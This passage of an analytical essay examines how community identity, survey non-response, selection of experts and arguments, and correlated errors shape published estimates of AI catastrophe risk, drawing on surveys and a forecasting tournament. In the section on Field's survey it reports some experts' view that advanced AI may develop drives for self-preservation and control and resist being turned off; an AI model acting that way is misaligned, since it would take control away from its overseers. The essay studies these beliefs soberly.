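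Nora's answer signals her identity and misleads the listener about her credence. Omar reports his credence accurately and isn't trying to signal anything, but the listener learns little about his model because he hardly has one. Priya's answer may partly signal her identity, but it still reveals both her credence and her model, so dismissing her estimate because she enjoys the approval would be a mistake.

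They would behave differently if their circumstances changed:

| | Someone pays for accuracy | Joins a group that says 1% | Finds strong evidence that the risk is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (believes 5%) | says 5% | says 1% | still says 50% |
| Omar (believes his friends) | says 50% | drifts towards 1% | waits to see what his friends think |
| Priya (believes her own reasoning) | says 50% | says 50% | lowers her estimate |

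Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have Nora in mind when they write of "claiming" a high p(doom). But they also say that people in the field constantly hear how powerful AI will be, which explains Omar. People like Omar are probably much more common than people like Nora, since most people dislike lying to their friends and nearly everybody takes some beliefs on trust. The other camp has people like Omar too, who think the risk is negligible because everyone at their company does.

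### What a listener can infer from a member's number

A listener who suspects that a speaker is repeating the group's answer can still learn something from it. Take the hypothesis that the speaker's own model of AI implies a high risk. The following figures are invented. A speaker who answers from her own model gives a high number 80% of the time if the model implies high risk, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. With probability s she gives the group's answer instead, and that is high nine times in ten whatever her model implies. The likelihood ratio of a high number is then

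LR(high) = [0.8(1 − s) + 0.9s] ÷ [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9s]

If she always answers from her own model, s is 0 and the ratio is 8. If she gives the group's answer half the time, the ratio falls to 0.85 ÷ 0.5 = 1.7, and if she gives it nine times in ten, the ratio is only 1.09. A listener who started at 50% would end at 89%, 63% or 52% in these three cases.

For a low number, the ratio in favour of the opposite hypothesis is

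LR(low) = [0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s] ÷ [0.2(1 − s) + 0.1s]

This is 3.3 when s is 0.5, enough to bring the same listener down from 50% to 23%. The listener therefore learns more from a low number from her than from a high one, because the group would rarely have given a low number. A low number also suggests that she was speaking for herself. The chance that she was only giving the group's answer falls from 50% to 15% after a low number and rises to 67% after a high one.

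The table adds a camp whose usual answer is low nine times in ten.

| Chance of giving the group's answer (s) | High number from the high camp | Low number from the high camp | Low number from the low camp | High number from the low camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.6 | 1.08 | 1.7 |

A listener should pay most attention to estimates that go against the views of the speaker's own group, such as 1% from a safety researcher or 30% from an accelerationist. People trust statements against interest for a similar reason, though here the speaker risks her friends' approval rather than her money.

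The listener doesn't need to know which speakers conform. If half of them always answer from their own models and the other half give the group's answer nine times in ten, the listener can use the average rate of conformity, 0.45, and gets a ratio of 1.8 for a high number. But speakers may also have motives for dissenting. If one speaker in ten gives a low number purely to stand out, the ratio for a low number at s = 0.5 drops from 3.3 to 2.3.

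A listener can also misjudge which group a speaker belongs to. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" is higher than one would expect from someone at a company that sells AI, but modest for someone in the AI safety community. So it counts as a statement against his own group only if that group is taken to be Anthropic.

The calculation treats Nora and Omar alike because neither is reporting a model of their own. Someone who only wants to know what a speaker believes should include answers like Nora's in s but not those like Omar's. That would make s smaller and a high number more informative.

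### How a community comes to share a number

A group can settle on similar estimates without anyone intending to signal. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a paper led by Shazeda Ahmed at Princeton, describes a setting where this could easily happen. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities have merged into a single "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Their common ideas come from the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future). The paper examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

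They begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group that reads books like *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and the future of humanity, and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the community's forums in her spare time. By now the same community has supplied her reading, her career plan and probably many of her friends. If asked for her p(doom), she will most likely have a sincere answer that is close to theirs. She may not be able to tell whether she is an Omar or a Priya.

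This account of how beliefs spread is plausible, but much of it fits any field. Physics students also join societies, read the same textbooks and take jobs through people they know, yet nobody treats belief in electrons as a mark of group membership. A community's ability to find its own mistakes matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the safety community's reliance on practices such as forecasting with the wider scientific community's reliance on peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Peer review could expose a weak argument for a high p(doom), but it would be less useful for judging the number itself, since a reviewer has no better way than a forecaster to check whether 10% is right.

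Ahmed and colleagues chose to study this community in depth rather than compare it with others, so their work can't show whether AI safety researchers influence each other's estimates more than, say, academics do when their colleagues all regard extinction as science fiction.

### Paying people to drop the party line

Political scientists have tried to measure expressive responding, which is answering a factual question in a way that expresses support for one's side. In 1988, after unemployment in the United States had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, over 80% of strong Republicans in a national survey said it had improved since 1980, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Some of the Democrats may have known that unemployment had fallen and not wanted to give Reagan the credit.

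Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested this by paying people for correct answers. They ran two nationally representative surveys, in 2004 and 2008, each with five questions about topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the number of people without health insurance. George W. Bush was president, so Republicans had a motive to understate most problems and Democrats to overstate them. A random group received $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. All respondents had a time limit to stop them looking up answers.

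Among partisans who received no payment, 39.6% of answers were errors that favoured their own party and 28.1% were errors that favoured the other party. Prior and colleagues treat the difference, 11.5 percentage points, as the partisan bias. Among partisans offered money, the difference was 6.1 points, a little over half as large.

Another random group in 2008 read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible and received no money for doing so. The bias in this group was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 among people who received neither the request nor the money. The request seems to have worked about as well as the money, but the samples were small, so the size of both effects is very uncertain.

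The people who knew most about politics showed the most bias when they had no incentive to be accurate, but this connection disappeared when they had one. Knowing the subject may therefore not protect AI experts from similar bias. Half of the respondents in 2008 also saw questions that mentioned President Bush, and the incentives had only about half as much effect on them, though that difference could be due to chance. A question that uses the term "p(doom)" may work like the version that mentioned Bush, since it reminds people which community likes to ask it.

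Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) got similar results in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. Prior and colleagues report that paying people for correct answers in those experiments shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half, and that also paying people to admit they didn't know shrank it further. Some respondents had apparently given their party's answer because they had no answer of their own. People who give a p(doom) when nobody offers them the option of declining could likewise be giving their group's number because they have none of their own.

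A smaller gap doesn't prove that the unpaid respondents were lying. Prior and colleagues point out that people who don't know a figure may guess along party lines because it is easy, and that a reward can make them guess more carefully. Researchers still disagree about whether expressive responding is mostly deliberate misreporting or mostly biased recall. Payment can also produce insincere answers, because someone who distrusts official statistics can take the money by giving the official answer without believing it.

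Other experiments found much less of the effect. In *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, Berinsky (2017) tried several ways of reducing expressive responses to political rumours, including the rumour among Republicans that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and concluded that such responses were not widespread. Graham and Yair (2023) describe the evidence for expressive responses as robust in some cases and absent in others. They studied the claim that Donald Trump really won the 2020 election, which its endorsers seem to believe more genuinely than people believe other false claims that researchers have tested.

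In the experiment closest to p(doom), run after a Trump election victory, Graham paid people for correct answers to economic questions whose answers nobody knew yet, a design he calls "betting on the future". Respondents had to rely on their general sense of the economy. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that the results gave no evidence of expressive responding. This makes some sense, because a person who knows the unemployment rate can choose to misreport it, while someone asked to predict it may have nothing to go on except an outlook they share with their party. If p(doom) estimates work the same way, we should expect more people like Omar than like Nora.

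This result wouldn't rule out the group's influence, since Omar gives the same answer whether or not anyone pays him. In *Partisan Expressive Responding*, Graham (2026) reviews two decades of this research and calls for experiments that isolate why people give partisan answers.

All of these experiments were about American politics, so they bear on AI risk only by analogy. Researchers couldn't pay people for correct answers about extinction, but they could include the plain request in half the questionnaires and see whether the high and low camps moved closer together. The match wouldn't be perfect, because the original request also told people that the questions had right and wrong answers and promised to show them how many they got right. Researchers could also ask half the respondents whether they belong to the AI safety community before asking for their p(doom), and ask the other half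 afterwards. If the two camps were further apart when the membership question came first, loyalty was affecting the numbers.

### Tools and agents

Field surveyed AI experts to look for patterns in their beliefs. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field based the statements on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

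The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Opinions about policy divided the same way. Participants who wanted artificial general intelligence soon gave the statement about turning AI off an average of 3.4 out of 5, while those who wanted it never to be built gave it 1.8.

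"Clusters" may be too strong a word. Field identified them from correlations between pairs of answers rather than by sorting people into groups, and many participants held views from both sides. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The comparison between professions is also fragile. The average ratings for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh (such as 1.86, 4.29 and 3.57), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

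Field also asked how well participants knew some ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in existence, whatever their final goals are. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew that term, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

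Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This is possible, but knowing the vocabulary is also a sign of having spent time in the community, where a newcomer would pick up the usual level of concern along with the terms. A sceptic who found the first few arguments weak would also have had little reason to learn the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was modest, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could similarly argue that alarm comes from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work.

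One part of the survey could in principle separate the effect of what participants know from the effect of the groups they belong to. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants then rated the nine statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to rule out chance.

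Field takes this resistance as support for the idea of two robust worldviews. But only 87 people were left by that point, about 22 per text, so the survey could reliably detect only a large difference between texts, of around 0.85 standard deviations. Also, few experts would change their minds after five minutes of reading, whether they had formed their views by careful thought or by listening to friends.

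### A shared model or a shared identity

A correlation between two beliefs about AI doesn't show whether they depend on the same view of what AI will be like or on group membership. In an invented example, half of all researchers think that future AI will have its own goals. Of these, 10% believe we can always turn AI off, and 10% believe the risks are overstated. In the other half, 70% hold each belief. Even if the two beliefs are unrelated within each half, their correlation across all researchers is 0.38, because both depend on whether a researcher expects AI to have its own goals. If the halves were instead divided by membership of the AI safety community, with the same percentages, the correlation would also be 0.38.

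Separating the explanations requires data on both group membership and the crux, which is whether AI will have its own goals. If a shared model produces the correlation, members and non-members who agree on the crux should give similar estimates of the risk. If a shared identity produces it, members should give similar estimates even when they disagree on the crux. This would require far more than seven safety researchers. It would also require good questions about the crux, because if membership tracks views that the questions miss, it will seem to matter more than it does.

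Another test is whether people's views on AI risk predict beliefs that have little to do with it. In American politics, someone's opinion on gun control helps to predict their opinion on taxes, though neither follows from the other, as we would expect if both reflected a shared identity. Field's survey included one statement of this kind, that some AI systems may deserve moral concern for their own welfare. Agreement with it was only weakly related to the other beliefs, which slightly favours a shared model over a shared identity. But the few safety researchers in the survey rated it a full point higher than academics did. The test is also imperfect, because someone who expects AI to have its own goals may for that reason think it could have interests.

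Following people over time would help to distinguish Omar from Priya, because he would adopt a new group's views and she wouldn't. People who change groups have often changed their minds already, so the best comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won a place on an AI safety fellowship and those who narrowly missed one. If the successful applicants had higher estimates a year later, the cause could be the arguments they heard or the people they spent time with. Giving the unsuccessful applicants the same reading list would partly separate these two explanations.

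A simpler check is to ask one person how likely each step toward catastrophe is and compare the product with their overall estimate. Someone who says 50% might also say that there is a 40% chance of anyone building superintelligence this century and a 30% chance of losing control if they do. Those answers multiply to 12%, which suggests that the person didn't derive the 50% from them. Someone who says 0.01% might grant a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 5% chance of losing control of it, which makes 2.5%, or 250 times their stated number. Other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse of AI, could explain the gap for the person who said 50%, but not for the person who said 0.01%, because adding routes can only raise the total.

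## Who gets counted and how independent their estimates are

The average of a group's estimates can mislead even when everyone states exactly what they believe. People with certain beliefs may be more likely to be in the group. Members may also have taken their beliefs from each other, in which case a hundred estimates provide much less information than a hundred independent ones would.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 researchers put the risk of AI catastrophe at 2% and the other 400 put it at 20%. The mean is 9.2% and the median is 2%. All 1,000 receive a survey, and 20% of the more worried group reply, compared with 10% of the rest, because they find the topic more interesting. The survey gets 80 honest answers of 20% and 60 honest answers of 2%, so its mean is 12.3% and its median is 20%.

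A general formula gives the size of the error in the mean:

error = r × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of people who reply, σ is the standard deviation of everybody's estimates, and r is the correlation between replying and giving a high estimate. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of those invited replied, and Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. If estimates vary about as much among everyone invited, a correlation of only 0.05 would raise the mean by 2.7 points, over four times the ordinary sampling error. A bigger survey with the same response rate wouldn't reduce this error, because the formula doesn't include the number of invitations. A random sample of about 70 researchers who all replied would typically estimate the mean just as accurately.

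### Who enters the field and who stays

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. People who think AI is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will change the world for the worse, so this would raise the field's average estimate. Kestin and Soares mention that career choice could also lower the average, presumably because people who expect AI to be deadly would rather not build it. The net effect is unclear for AI researchers as a whole, but clearer for AI safety, which mostly attracts people who already think the danger is serious. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasting has the same bias, since forecasters overlap with effective altruists and a high p(doom) is a reason to take up forecasting.

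A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares such groups to specialists in the philosophy of religion. Most of these specialists believe in God, but it would be misleading to conclude that most philosophers do. The comparison is fair, but the specialists are also the people who know the arguments best.

The best measurement of how much the choice of group matters comes from a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Respondents assumed that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "existential catastrophe".

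| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, which probably explains why those attendees replied so readily. The attendees made up a little over a third of the people invited but gave two-thirds of the 170 answers, and the overall mean was 18%. If each group were weighted by the number invited, the mean would be about 12%. In the AI Impacts surveys, published researchers who answered a nearly identical question gave a mean of 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, both lower than the mean of either conference group. Enthusiasm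 for AI can't fully explain the conference groups' higher estimates, because many attendees of the philosophy conference were critical of bold claims about AI progress.

A group's average estimate can also change because people leave. If 50 employees at a company say 20% and 50 say 2%, and a tenth of the worried ones resign each year, the average falls from 11% to below 9% after five years, though nobody has changed their mind. In the Palisade interviews that SMARTmania describes, Neel Nanda said that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish did leave Anthropic, because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. In AI safety, departures should raise the average instead, since a researcher who stops believing in the danger has little reason to stay. No one seems to have followed researchers for long enough to measure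 either effect.

In most fields, events would eventually expose a bias of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor note that if election forecasters all favoured incumbents, the mistake would be obvious after a few elections. They suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on what people believed when they joined the field, because so little evidence arrives to change anyone's mind.

### Who answers a survey

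Grace and colleagues tried to prevent worried researchers from replying more often than others. Their invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They also offered everyone $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. Payment helps because it attracts people with no special interest in the subject. But the emails linked to earlier surveys, so anyone who clicked could work out what this one would ask.

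They then used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely as average to reply, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. In the abstract of the later journal version, Grace and colleagues describe most groups as responding at similar rates, which is closer to true for people in Asia than for people in industry. But the imbalance probably had little effect on the results. Researchers in industry and academia had the same median answer on extinction, 5%. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median of 10%, so a shortage of them would make the overall result slightly too low.

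This check compares people's jobs and citations, but researchers with identical careers can differ about AI risk. Only 10.3% of the survey's respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is some indication of their interest in the topic. Suppose those people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, and their mean estimate was 20 percentage points higher. Correcting for their overrepresentation would lower the survey's mean by only about one percentage point. If everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero, the mean for everyone invited would still be 2.4%, but the median would be zero.

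The response rate fell to 10% in the 2024 survey. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. At this rate, the same correlation between worry and replying would cause an error about a quarter larger than in 2023. The leading AI companies also now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds its participants, so the sample probably contains too few of their researchers, and nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the average estimate.

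Some sceptics refuse on principle to answer, as Dietterich did, and each refusal raises the average. A sceptic also told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't answer such a biased questionnaire. They pressed some of the people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether non-response had biased the results. It would be better to pay a small random sample of non-respondents enough that most of them answer, and to ask them only the question about extinction.

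In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace writes that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The checks partly support her. They make it unlikely that most respondents were obsessed with AI risk, but they can't rule out an error of a few percentage points, which is more than the mean rose between 2023 and 2024.

### An audience at Harvard

Selection is far stronger when people choose to spend an evening on the subject, as Soares's audience did at Harvard. Their median estimate before he spoke was about 50%, ten times the researchers' 5% in 2023. Besides the audience's decision to attend, the gap may also reflect changes to the question, which assumed unimpeded development and offered ranges instead of free answers. Kestin and Soares name two more possible reasons. Most of the audience worked outside academia or had retired, and AI had advanced considerably in the more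 than two years between the surveys.

Another question from the same evening helps to separate these explanations. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a student association's 2024 survey, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the identical statement, and 70% of American voters had agreed in a 2023 poll. The statement included no extra assumption, so the wording can't explain the difference. Time might explain some of it, but the audience's choice to attend probably explains more.

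The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their median rose to the 60–80% range.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
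|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The trend across the other groups is more convincing. Before the event, newcomers and well-read attendees gave similar estimates, so familiarity with the arguments doesn't explain why the audience started so high. If the other 40 people, who answered only the first survey, didn't change their minds, the average rise was 4.4 points rather than 6.4. Some of those who answered both surveys may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study.

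### Whom journalists quote

Palisade's interviews show how the experts who are easiest to reach can differ from the field as a whole. SMARTmania reports that the makers found interviewees through their own contacts, that people with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and released 12. It discloses all this, but a headline quoting one of the twelve is too short to include it. NDTV's explainer likewise opened with Coxon's resignation and Hinton's 10% before turning to a broader survey.

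Reporters can give a distorted picture of expert opinion even without a bias towards alarm. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 26% of researchers gave estimates of at least 25%, and 49% gave estimates below 10%. Suppose a reporter calls four of them at random and quotes the highest and lowest estimates for balance. There is a 64% chance that the article will pair an estimate of at least 25% with one below 10%, leaving out the two in between.

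Journalists most often quote company leaders, whose views differ from those of other experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes an expert panel whose median member expected much slower progress than the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. That comparison doesn't cover the risk of catastrophe, and nobody seems to have counted the p(doom) estimates in the press and compared them with those of the researchers journalists could have called.

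### The arguments are selected too

The forecaster Nuño Sempere applies this worry to arguments as well as people. He argues that a small, capable community has spent years looking for and spreading reasons to think AI is dangerous, while no comparable group has put the same effort into finding reasons to think it is safe. Someone who studies the subject with an open mind will therefore meet more and better-developed arguments for high risk, even if equally good arguments exist on both sides.

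The effect could be large. Suppose there are 20 arguments on each side, all sound, and each should change a person's odds by a factor of 1.3. People have found 16 of the arguments for high risk and four of those for low risk. A newcomer who starts at 5% and takes these 20 as a fair sample will multiply the odds by 1.3 a net 12 times and end at 55%. With all 40 arguments, the newcomer would have stayed at 5%. The Harvard newcomers raised their estimates by an average of 12 points in about an hour, which shows how readily people respond to the arguments they happen to encounter.

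The number of arguments on each side is weak evidence either way. There may be more arguments for worry because the arguments are good, so people who examine the question honestly become worried and write more of them. But the imbalance would look much the same if the arguments were mediocre, since people who find a danger far-fetched seldom spend their careers refuting it.

Another reply is that worried people do write down the opposing case. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists counterarguments beside its arguments. For example, it answers the claim that building systems nobody understands is unusually reckless by pointing out that people have long used biological products without deeply understanding how they work. Such lists help, but a counterargument is usually developed further when someone who believes it spends years on it. Readers can also judge each argument on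 its merits, and a valid argument remains valid however it was found, but they can't judge arguments that nobody has developed.

Sceptics are subject to selection effects too. Engineers who see AI as an ordinary tool are comfortable building it, and they hear mostly from colleagues who feel the same. Companies can pay for arguments that their products are safe, and they have more money than the safety community. Sceptics who come to accept the arguments for AI risk stop being sceptics, so only the unpersuaded remain. Neither their continued doubt nor the continued alarm of people who are worried shows whether those arguments are sound.

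### Counting the same reasoning twice

Suppose one researcher's own reasoning leads her to 30%, while two colleagues each arrive at 5%. The average is 13.3%. The colleagues respect her judgement and move halfway towards her, to 17.5%. The average of the three stated probabilities is now 21.7%, and her reasoning has two-thirds of the weight. If she then hears that her colleagues have moved closer to her view, she may take this as confirmation, even though the change reflects only her own opinion.

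If all three instead move halfway towards their shared average, they will say 21.7%, 9.2% and 9.2%. The average stays at 13.3%, but the gap between highest and lowest shrinks from 25 points to 12.5, so an outsider will think the question is more settled than it is. Deference to a few admired people hides disagreement too, and it also shifts the average towards their estimates.

Each of them is right to adjust, since other people's opinions are evidence, but this causes trouble when a listener can't tell how much they have already adjusted. They can solve this by reporting both an independent impression, which is what they would believe from their own reasoning alone, and an overall view, which also allows for what others think. The researcher might say, "My own reasoning gives 30%, but given how many careful people disagree, I would act on 15%." The 15% is her best single guess, but someone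 combining many people's estimates should use the 30% and adjust once, at the end.

Surveys rarely separate estimates that researchers formed independently from those influenced by other people's estimates. If researchers follow the link in an AI Impacts invitation, see the previous median and move their own estimates towards it, the next median will look like independent support for the previous one. The claim that half of all researchers say at least 10% may give a layperson good reason to worry, but the reasoning becomes circular when researchers rely on that claim for their own estimates.

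After years of discussing the subject, few people could set aside others' opinions and give a fully independent impression. Even if they could, their impressions might not be statistically independent, since two people who have never met may pick up the same mistake from the same book.

### How many independent estimates?

Grace and colleagues hope that errors will partly cancel out, since averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, because most forecasters might share the same biases. The disagreement turns on a quantity called ρ (rho), the correlation between the errors of two typical experts. If n equally skilled experts each have an error with variance σ², the variance of their average error is

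σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance is simply σ² ÷ n. The effective number of independent estimates is the number of truly independent experts whose average would be equally reliable:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

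If experts' errors correlate at ρ, any number of experts is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ ρ independent ones. When ρ is 0.3, 100 experts and 1,000 experts are both equivalent to about 3.3. Field found most of the survey's safety researchers through a single fellowship in Cambridge. If only seven of them rated the statements and their errors correlate at 0.3, they are equivalent to 2.5 independent experts, and the true correlation among people with the same training may well be higher.

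Nobody can measure ρ for p(doom), because that would require knowing the right answer. Nobody can infer it from the spread of the estimates either, because an error that everyone shares doesn't change the gaps between them. If ρ were 0.3 in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a spread of 23 points among individuals would imply a typical shared error of about 15 points. The mean of 16.2% could then be much further from the truth than its sampling error of 0.6 points suggests.

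The formula also implies that a survey organiser can gain more by recruiting experts from a different background than by adding more of the same kind. Going from 100 to 1,000 experts of the same kind, with ρ at 0.3, adds less than a tenth of an independent estimate. Ten equally skilled people from a different background would add 2.7 independent estimates if their errors correlated at 0.3 with each other's but not at all with the first group's.

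## What a forecasting tournament revealed about long-range estimates

If experts with similar backgrounds share errors, one remedy is to put the same questions to people with a different background and let the two groups argue. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. The two groups mostly didn't converge on good estimates, which *The Extinction Tournament* describes as the goal of combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction.

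Hadshar says the tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two figures are probably swapped. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described it in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

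1. Each participant gave forecasts and reasons alone, without seeing anybody else's.
2. Superforecasters formed teams with other superforecasters, and experts with experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and revised its own again.

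Every participant had to estimate the risks of extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and to answer a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an AI catastrophe was three pages long. Differences in what people meant by "doom" therefore can't explain much of the disagreement that followed.

The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for participants whose short-range forecasts had proved accurate. They also gave prizes to participants whose teammates voted their explanations the most useful. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, paying participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Participants gave their own long-range estimates separately and earned nothing for them. Karger says that the published report relies mainly on these unpaid answers.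 Hadshar lists incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys, but the advantage of the best-known numbers is the months of thought and discussion behind them.

Participants had less reason to worry about their public reputations than someone who gives a p(doom) to a journalist. One of them, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, remembered a team of about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames". This anonymity removes the reward for giving a startling number in public. It does less to weaken the wish to agree with one's own side, because participants talked only to their own side throughout the second stage.

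### What the two groups said

In the tournament, extinction meant AI reducing the world's population to below 5,000, and catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. A takeover that left most people alive would count as neither, so these events are narrower than the one AI Impacts asks about. The table gives the median estimates Hadshar reports for each group and for the fifth of each group who best predicted other people's forecasts.

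| Group (people) | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29–30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts best at predicting others (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

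Individual estimates differed far more than the medians did. In the first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 21.9%, while at least one other put it at zero.

The experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from their different estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely it thought such a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. The results are similar, at 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' figures were 4% for catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, a ratio of less than 2%. Both groups apparently thought that an AI catastrophe, unlike a nuclear one, would have a substantial chance of leading to extinction.

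The estimates in the 2030 column differ sharply from those of autumn 2026. Half of these AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2030 at one in 5,000 or less. Nikola Jurkovic's estimate for the same date is 50%, though it includes disempowerment and assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Those differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,500. Four years of rapid progress may have changed people's minds, and Jurkovic may never have agreed with the experts of 2022.

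Experts and superforecasters in the tournament gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts. This is evidence against the idea that experts give higher numbers for any disaster, whether out of habit or because they handle small probabilities badly. Karger points out that past data provide a base rate for natural extinction. The groups disagreed where no such data exist, as with AI, and also over nuclear war, where the specialists' estimate of extinction was about seven times the superforecasters'.

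The makeup of the groups may explain part of the gap. According to a passage a commenter quoted from the tournament report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample because they were people willing to spend four months on the project. Another commenter suggested that experts who volunteer to debate catastrophe with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas, and proposed inviting university staff from unrelated fields as a comparison. The superforecasters also selected themselves. Three told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real, so a full sample of superforecasters might have given even lower estimates.

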